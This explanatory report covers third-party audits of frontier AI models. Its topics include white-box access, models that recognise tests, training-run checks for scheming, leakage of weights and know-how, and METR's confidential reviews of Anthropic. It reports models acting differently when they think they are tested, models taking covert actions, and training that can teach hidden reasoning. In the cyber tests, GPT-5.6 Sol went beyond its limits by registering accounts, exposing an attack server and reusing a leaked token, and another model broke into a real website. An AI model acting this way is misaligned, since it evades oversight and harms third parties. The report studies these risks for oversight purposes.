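The term *I* measures how much the reading adds to what the auditor already knows about the new answer. If the auditor has already learned the whole rule from a truthful explanation, *I* is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction. White-box access can therefore help most when the auditor has reason to doubt a model's explanations.

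The benefit of deeper access depends on what is hidden in the model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box tools helped it find biases about race, but steering lowered its score by 0.21 on biases about age. Black-box audits did much better on models whose outputs openly mentioned their bias (correlation 0.79).

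All these experiments used planted behaviours, and according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave traces, or they may be harder to find, because a team may have deliberately trained the model to fool auditors.

### Models that recognise tests

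Evidence from outputs is useful only if the model behaves the same way in a test as it will afterwards. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and some behave better when they write this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume this affects every black-box result.

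The most direct evidence comes from an experiment Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers cannot run this experiment.

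Reading the reasoning also misses cases where the model recognises a test but does not write that down. In its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found awareness of a test in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, but estimated the rate of unwritten awareness at 6.5% using tools that interpret internal signals. When Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with recognising tests in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

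The 6.5% figure calls for some caution because it relies partly on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property such as deception from a model's internal signals. In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagger but also reacted to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, although Taylor and colleagues found that doing so would have improved its judgements somewhat. Anthropic's suppression experiment is stronger evidence because it measured a change in behaviour, though steering might itself cause misbehaviour.

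Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the ability to fine-tune the model and access to its raw reasoning, its internal signals, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes that they get every kind of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but there is a good argument for it. A developer that had to look inside its model to reach a conclusion can hardly expect an auditor to confirm it from outputs alone. The need for deeper access may also be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

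### Looking at how the model was trained

Even with full access to a finished model, auditors may miss signs of scheming that were visible earlier in training. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such a model would escape detection if it schemed only when it was unlikely to be caught and its reasoning was too obscure for evaluators to follow. An earlier version saved during training might have been less careful or easier to understand.

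Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment: testing saved versions of the model, inspecting the data and tasks used in training, and reviewing the developer's decisions during training. Testing saved versions is the easiest place to start, because the developer can run the evaluator's tests itself and return the results. The work can also happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

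Reviewing a developer's decisions could reveal a problem that no test of the final model would. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning and trains it on examples with nicer reasoning. The passages become rarer but later return in another form, so the developer repeats the training. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer may have taught the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing how it behaves. An auditor who read only the finished model's reasoning would find it reassuring, but one who also saw the record of repairs would have reason not to trust it.

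The case for these assessments is more speculative than the case for fine-tuning. Apollo Research, which plans to offer them, says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so nobody knows how to test for one properly even with perfect access.

### When outputs are enough

White-box tools may add little when the auditor only wants to know what a model can do. If the model without safeguards writes a working attack program, reading its internal signals doesn't strengthen the proof. If it fails, the auditor can try better prompts and then fine-tune it, which needs AL2 access at most.

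Extra signals also bring more false alarms, which make up a larger share of warnings when the problem is rare. Suppose a probe correctly flags 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 10 of 200 models sandbag, the probe will flag 9 of them along with 19 honest models, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. An auditor could still use the probe to decide where to look, but should not fail a model on that evidence alone.

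Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is less useful to evaluators who have too few days to study it. Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For the chemical-weapons claim, an auditor with limited bargaining power should therefore ask first for a version of the model without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and several weeks to work. Access to internal signals would be more useful if the developer also claimed that the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

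## What does a developer give away by being tested?

A developer that lets an auditor ask a model questions and read its answers reveals almost nothing about the model's weights. The developer risks more when the auditor looks inside the model or learns how it was trained. The auditor also takes a risk, because a developer that sees the test questions can train a model on them.

### Why weights and know-how leak differently

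Suppose the model in the invented audit has a trillion weights, at 8 bits each. They would fill a one-terabyte file, about as much as an ordinary laptop can store. Nobody could memorise the file, and half of it would not run. But a thief with a full copy could use the model immediately, without understanding how the developer made it.

An auditor who understands a developer's know-how can take it elsewhere. For example, if the training record shows that the model improved sharply once the developer saved its hardest examples for the end of training, the auditor could repeat that at a new job years later, perhaps without remembering where it came from. Even a fragment of know-how can be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that learning eight months' worth of better methods would halve the computing power a rival needs, for example from $1 billion worth to $500 million. The rival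 would still need data, chips and skilled staff.

Both kinds of secret have reached the wrong people. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two cases. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In the other case, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. The LLaMA leak is the closer precedent for an audit, although Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, which developers of closed models rarely do.

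### How many bits leave in a test

The table compares the data that might leave the developer's computers in the hypothetical audit. It assumes 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so recording one token takes about 17 bits. Each of the model's 100 layers produces 16,000 numbers per token, and each number takes 16 bits.

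| What leaves | Calculation | Bits | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no verdict on each answer | 500 × 1 | 500 | One 16-billionth |
| One sentence about a training method | 100 characters × 8 | 800 | One 10-billionth |
| The text of the answers | 500 × 1,000 × 17 | 8.5 million | About one millionth |
| The probability of every possible next token | 500 × 1,000 × 100,000 × 16 | 800 billion | One tenth |
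| The weights themselves | 1 trillion × 8 | 8 trillion | The same |
| The raw internal signals | 500 × 1,000 × 100 × 16,000 × 16 | About 13 trillion | 1.6 times as much |

If the auditor needs only the text, capping the amount of data that can be sent out protects the weights very well. At 10 million bits per audit, a thief would need 800,000 audits to copy all the weights. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could otherwise transfer them in a little over two hours.

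The cap no longer protects the weights if the auditor takes away the raw internal signals, because any cap high enough for the signals would also be high enough for the weights. A guard who checks outgoing files might not notice the difference, since both are long lists of numbers. The developer can avoid this by letting the auditor process the signals on the developer's computers and take away only the results. A probe that gives each of 500 answers a 16-bit score would produce just 8,000 bits. But the auditor then can't go back to the signals later to look for something that nobody had thought to measure.

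No practical limit on how much data leaves a computer (an egress limit) can protect an idea that fits in a sentence. Even 500 yes-or-no verdicts can encode 62 characters at 8 bits each, so a dishonest insider could in theory spell out a short secret in a false list of results. The insider wouldn't need to, though, because anyone who has read the secret can remember it. To protect know-how, a developer has to control what people see or what they do afterwards.

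The auditor's verdict can also reveal know-how. If the auditor reports that the model's new abilities came from longer reasoning and hardly at all from extra training data, rivals would learn where to spend their money, so the developer might ask to redact that sentence.

### What ordinary queries have recovered

Outsiders have already learned things that developers meant to hide, using only the programming interfaces sold to customers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a mathematically equivalent form of the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

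"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" confirmed the widths of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, 1,024 and 2,048. Width is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token, and it often indicates the model's total size. For the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper recovered the exact width for under $200 and estimated that extracting the whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. The method had proved accurate on models with known widths, coming within one of the true width for five out of six.

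The final layer is only a small part of a model, and nobody has shown that the same approach could recover the rest. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to extract the layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. With ordinary customer access, the attack is therefore mostly of historical interest, but an auditor with grey-box access may receive signals that developers now restrict for everyone else.

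### Copying abilities instead of weights

A rival can also imitate a model without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and some have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission.

Distillation is a good test of whether a cap on volume protects a model, because the imitator needs only text. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with public weights. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 0.8% before further training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. It scored between 52% and 55% when the training examples also included reasoning written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The reasoning helped much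 less on MATH, a harder test, where it raised the score from 11.3% to between 12.1% and 16.3%.

The small model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, though still a fair amount, so developers have a reason to show customers only summaries. Auditors often need the full reasoning to look for deception, so an imitator may learn more from a page of what auditors read than from a page of what customers read.

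Facts may be harder to copy than skills through on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher model corrects them token by token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with small models, using teachers that had learned new facts, a new skill or both. The students picked up the skill but not the facts. A rival who used this method on the model in the invented audit might therefore gain its skill at planning an experiment without learning any secret chemistry. Ordinary distillation can still pass on facts, since the teacher's answers can state them.

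Anthropic has made much larger accusations in 2026. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, the company told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges since April through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

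Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, supported the accusations in September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese companies and contends that distillation is the core of their development strategy. That claim is harder to establish than the number of exchanges, and the advisory gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of 2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate AI research technique. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins.

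The accusations give a rough idea of how much text an imitator wants. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 270 billion bits, or 3% of the size of the weights in the invented audit. Imitation therefore needs far less data than theft, but it would still take 32,000 times as many answers as the 500 the auditor collects. If a model is already on sale, those 500 add almost nothing to what a determined rival can get by opening accounts. If the developer hasn't released the model yet, the auditor's copy of the answers is more sensitive because nobody else outside the company has any.

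### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues offer the fullest account so far of what can go wrong when outsiders test a closed model. They identify seven risks, and treat the use of a model to cause harm as a possible outcome of the others:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one. This is the risk to know-how.
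- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden behaviour.
- **Jailbreaks:** someone finds inputs that get past the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access continues after the test should have ended, and someone exploits it.

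Their Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that the access is a primary means of attack, and that the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low one that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix lists no risk:

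| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |
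| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings fit the distinction between weights and know-how. In the ratings, access to the model's internals contributes most to theft of the model, while access to training data contributes most to its reconstruction. A developer worried mainly about theft could let an auditor read the training record under supervision but withhold access to the weights, while one worried mainly about revealing its methods might prefer the opposite.

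Accidental exposure of test results has a high rating because results that describe how a model failed can show an attacker where its defences are weak. An auditor therefore has to protect its own findings as well as the developer's material. Know-how can also leak by accident. In one of the report's examples, a contractor left open a folder that listed which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

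Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, but fine-tuning, which requires this access, has been one of the most useful tools for auditors. Much of the risk comes from changes that reach the developer's customers. The report recommends sandboxed fine-tuning, where the auditor works on the model in an isolated environment. If the developer deletes the altered copy afterwards, nobody else will use it.

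The matrix is better as a checklist than as a measurement. It came out of three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the project drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. The ratings are the experts' judgements of how access could help an attacker, not estimates of how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. Many of the examples don't involve audits, partly because companies disclose few incidents. Google, which supported the project, develops Gemini and so has an interest in how much access auditors get. However, the report uses the risks to argue for matching protections to the kind of access, not for keeping auditors out.

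### When the tester's computers are the weak point

The same kind of access can be safe with one host and dangerous with another. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes incidents in July 2026 at two outside testers that were testing how well models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards reduced.

AISI's testers had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They told the models which simulated networks to attack but gave no clear rules for using the rest of the internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the intended limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, though the setup did not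 work. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, meant to run its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

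OpenAI describes no loss of weights or know-how in either case, but a test environment that fails to contain a model's actions may also fail to contain confidential data. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other company's model had left in public view. The token had nothing to do with either company's training methods, but the incident is especially relevant to auditors with several clients because it shows how material from one developer's test can end up in another's.

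This is only OpenAI's account, and a developer has some interest in saying the problem was on the tester's side. Running every test on the developer's own computers would not necessarily be safer. OpenAI writes that the environments in which developers build models also need better protection, and refers to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing on the developer's computers would also require the auditor to trust the developer with the test questions.

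The defences a host needs depend on who might attack. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends classifying threats by the attacker's resources and intentions. Staff training may be enough to prevent a careless disclosure, but it will not stop a government that is trying to steal the model's weights.

### The auditor's questions are secret too

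In the invented case, the auditor sends its 500 questions through the developer's interface, so the developer receives them as readable text. The questions can be copied instantly, and they lose much of their value once the wrong people have seen them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even a developer that promises to keep no logs could accidentally include the questions in later training.

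Such leaks seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that this contamination raises scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Frontier models are among the largest, so contamination may distort their scores the most.

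A developer can also get a misleading score without training on any of the questions. Singh and colleagues (2025) showed that one frontier developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would still be about 20 points above the true level on average. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the developer to name one version before the test begins.

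In a test for dangerous abilities, leaked questions could distort the result in either direction. If the questions and their answers accidentally ended up in the training data, the model would do better on them, and an honest developer's model would look more dangerous than it was. A dishonest developer could train the model to fail those questions and leave the rest of its knowledge of chemical weapons intact, so the auditor would report reassuring results about a dangerous model. The questions might also be hazardous in themselves, since a good question about making a weapon can hint at which steps matter most.

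Even without evidence of cheating, a developer's access to the questions can damage trust in a result. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created and kept mostly private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back some that OpenAI had not seen. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

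The auditor in the invented case could hold back questions too. It might send 250 of the 500 in the first audit and save the rest until the developer's next model. Suppose that model answered 10 of the old questions and 75 of the new ones. If the auditor had divided the questions at random, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and the auditor would have good reason to suspect that someone had trained the model to fail the old ones. The auditor could make this comparison only once, because the developer would then have seen all 500 questions.

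## What do confidentiality agreements and on-site access achieve?

A confidentiality agreement lets an auditor read a developer's secrets in return for promises about how the auditor will use them. If the auditor also works in the developer's offices, the files never have to leave. Outsiders have learned a lot this way, and in one case their questions led a developer to correct its report. But the developer usually decides which evidence the auditor may publish, so the public learns much less than the auditor.

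Developers typically grant such access through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, according to Brundage and colleagues. Much of the public detail comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reports what each company let it see and publish.

### What an agreement has to settle

The developer and the auditor in the invented case might agree on terms like these:

| Term | What they might agree |
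|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor may test the finished model and a version without safeguards, and may read the training record |
| Permitted use | The auditor may use what it learns to judge the chemical-weapons claim and for nothing else |
| People and devices | Five named people may see the material, on computers that the developer supplies |
| Review before publication | The developer has two weeks to read the draft and point out errors and secrets |
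| Redaction | The developer may remove secrets but may not change the conclusions, and the auditor may tell readers that it removed something |
| Remedies | If the auditor leaks, the developer may end its access, sue for damages and ask a court to forbid further disclosure |
| Payment | The auditor receives a fixed fee whatever it concludes, or no fee at all |

Remedies are the weakest part of a confidentiality agreement. A court can order an auditor to stop repeating a secret, but a rival that has learned it will still know it. Damages may not help much either, because the auditor may be unable to pay for the loss. METR's *Updates*, a list of the nonprofit's publications, records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. That is only a seventh of the $500 million that a rival might save by learning eight months' worth of better training methods. A developer therefore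 relies mainly on preventing leaks, and on the auditor's fear that no developer would give it access again.

Who pays an auditor affects the public's trust more than the developer's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes significant use of free tokens to run the companies' models.

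### How an auditor keeps a secret

METR (2026) describes its confidentiality rules, which mainly guard against careless conversation and leaks from its computers. It sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which developer's model they are testing. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves, and nobody else at METR can read its answers. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations.

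Some of the rules deal with leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a meeting's name, which may appear on a display outside the room. Staff also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, because if they always denied having access when they lacked it, their silence would reveal when they had it.

Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

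Working at the developer's offices reduces this risk because the auditor needs fewer confidential files on its own computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Working on site also creates a new risk for the auditor, because the developer controls the privacy of any notes or test questions kept on its equipment.

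Auditors with inside access can also find faults that no outside test would reveal. In two exercises in 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and both times they found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Checking a developer's own report

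METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example of a detailed review under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. From August 2025, a small METR team read the full draft of the report and the proposed redactions, and questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

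METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would secretly weaken a relevant ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing suspicious thoughts in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide those thoughts. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

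This correction is good evidence that private questioning works, at least with a cooperative developer, but weaker evidence that METR would have caught a dishonest one. To check for misrepresentation, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model.

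Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR understood that Anthropic would look only for leaked secrets and would not seek to approve the conclusions, but this understanding was informal.

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
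- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small and reasonable. They covered details of how Anthropic filters data, trains models and plans research. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how the models differed from earlier ones. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it had withheld about those differences.

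Readers of the final review might not realise how much the process had changed the report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR handled this better in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review, which judged the report as Anthropic had first submitted it, and an updated one, and it recommended the original.

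### Four companies and a silent exit

The next arrangement gave companies less control over the final text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning, and see information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

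METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company chose which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

In return, METR let any company withdraw for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until the company had approved its information for the report. If six companies had started and the two with the most worrying results had left, the public report could have looked the same as if only four had ever taken part. This option may have made it easier to recruit four competitors to an untested process, but it also means readers should not treat the results as typical of the industry.

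METR acknowledged other compromises. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details without saying where. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected these decisions, though an auditor without that need might have dropped the same claims.

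### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR's general approach to risk assessment, published in October 2026, describes terms that let METR disclose that a company has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR puts this in a short redaction statement at the top of a report.

The statement protects the secret while letting readers see how much they must rely on METR's judgement. In the invented audit, it might read, "The developer removed two passages about training methods. Neither affected our conclusion." A reader could then give the verdict about as much weight as if the auditor had published everything. If the auditor instead wrote that its conclusion depended mainly on one of those passages, the reader would know to be more careful.

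A redaction statement doesn't cover evidence that the developer never put in its report, so readers may have to take a lot on trust even when nothing is redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it summarised without publishing the underlying evidence. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

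### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest test of these terms was its November 2026 assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, or about 27 person-weeks in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

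The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and did not ask to try the models. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

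Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. It had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

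That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The published figures therefore support some acceleration more clearly than they support a doubling. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The main items fall into three groups:

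| METR described it in public | METR saw it but could not describe it | METR did not examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in combined test scores, with ranges | Key intermediate measures | The division of computing power between capability and safety |
| Some of what staff said in interviews and informal polls | Estimates of how fast training methods were improving | How the unreleased models performed in METR's own tests |
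| METR's guess at how much of the acceleration came from AI | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | |

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The middle column makes this reason plausible, since a rival would gain a lot from knowing which methods were improving fastest and what was holding Anthropic back. An audit of research speed is especially hard because the evidence the auditor needs is largely the know-how that the developer wants to hide. In the chemical-weapons audit, the most important evidence would be the model's answers, and the developer could let the auditor describe many of those without revealing how it trained the model.

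METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Publishing it would not necessarily have settled the question, but this ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to the public, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

### The private and public versions of a risk report

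METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speedup above twofold plausible.

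METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

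The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. METR could discover this omission, but readers of the public report could not. Although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, the public still learned of the difference. In this case, confidential access helped outsiders who could not see the full private report.

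### Can an auditor criticise a company it depends on?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI developers, and Gyges believes the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that bank supervisors are government regulators and METR is not.

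METR's disclosures support part of this criticism. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and turned it down. METR sensibly had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but the episode shows that the two organisations recruit from the same pool of people.

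METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, it wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It found that a staff survey had too few participants and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Five months after METR published that review, Anthropic gave it employee-like access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR still agreed, partly because of other evidence, that the risk was very low. A better test of its independence would be a finding that Anthropic should not release a profitable model.

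### Secrets that people remember

An agreement can require an auditor to delete files, but the auditor will still remember what was in them. The METR team that worked at Anthropic saw estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details of what was slowing the company down. A team member who later joined a rival could, without repeating anything confidential, steer it away from an experiment that Anthropic had found useless, and Anthropic would find this very hard to prove.

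Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies. If training methods improve quickly, what an auditor remembers might lose much of its value after a year's delay. But the delay would also make auditing jobs less attractive to the experts that auditors need. Limiting who sees each secret also helps and is less burdensome, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to check the auditor's reasoning. METR faced this problem in its 2025 review, when only a small team could read Anthropic's material at first. It later got permission to discuss the review with the rest of its core staff.

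### What the public can do with a hidden answer

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that METR isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also helps people tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Because competitors find it hard to share details privately, publication is the main way they learn about each other's safety work. METR's November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell short of this standard because of the redactions.

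On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for an unredacted copy of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

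Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because competitors would see a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose giving full audit reports to company boards, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to the public. But members of parliament would need technical advisers to interpret evidence that specialists disagree about, and each adviser would be another person who could leak it.

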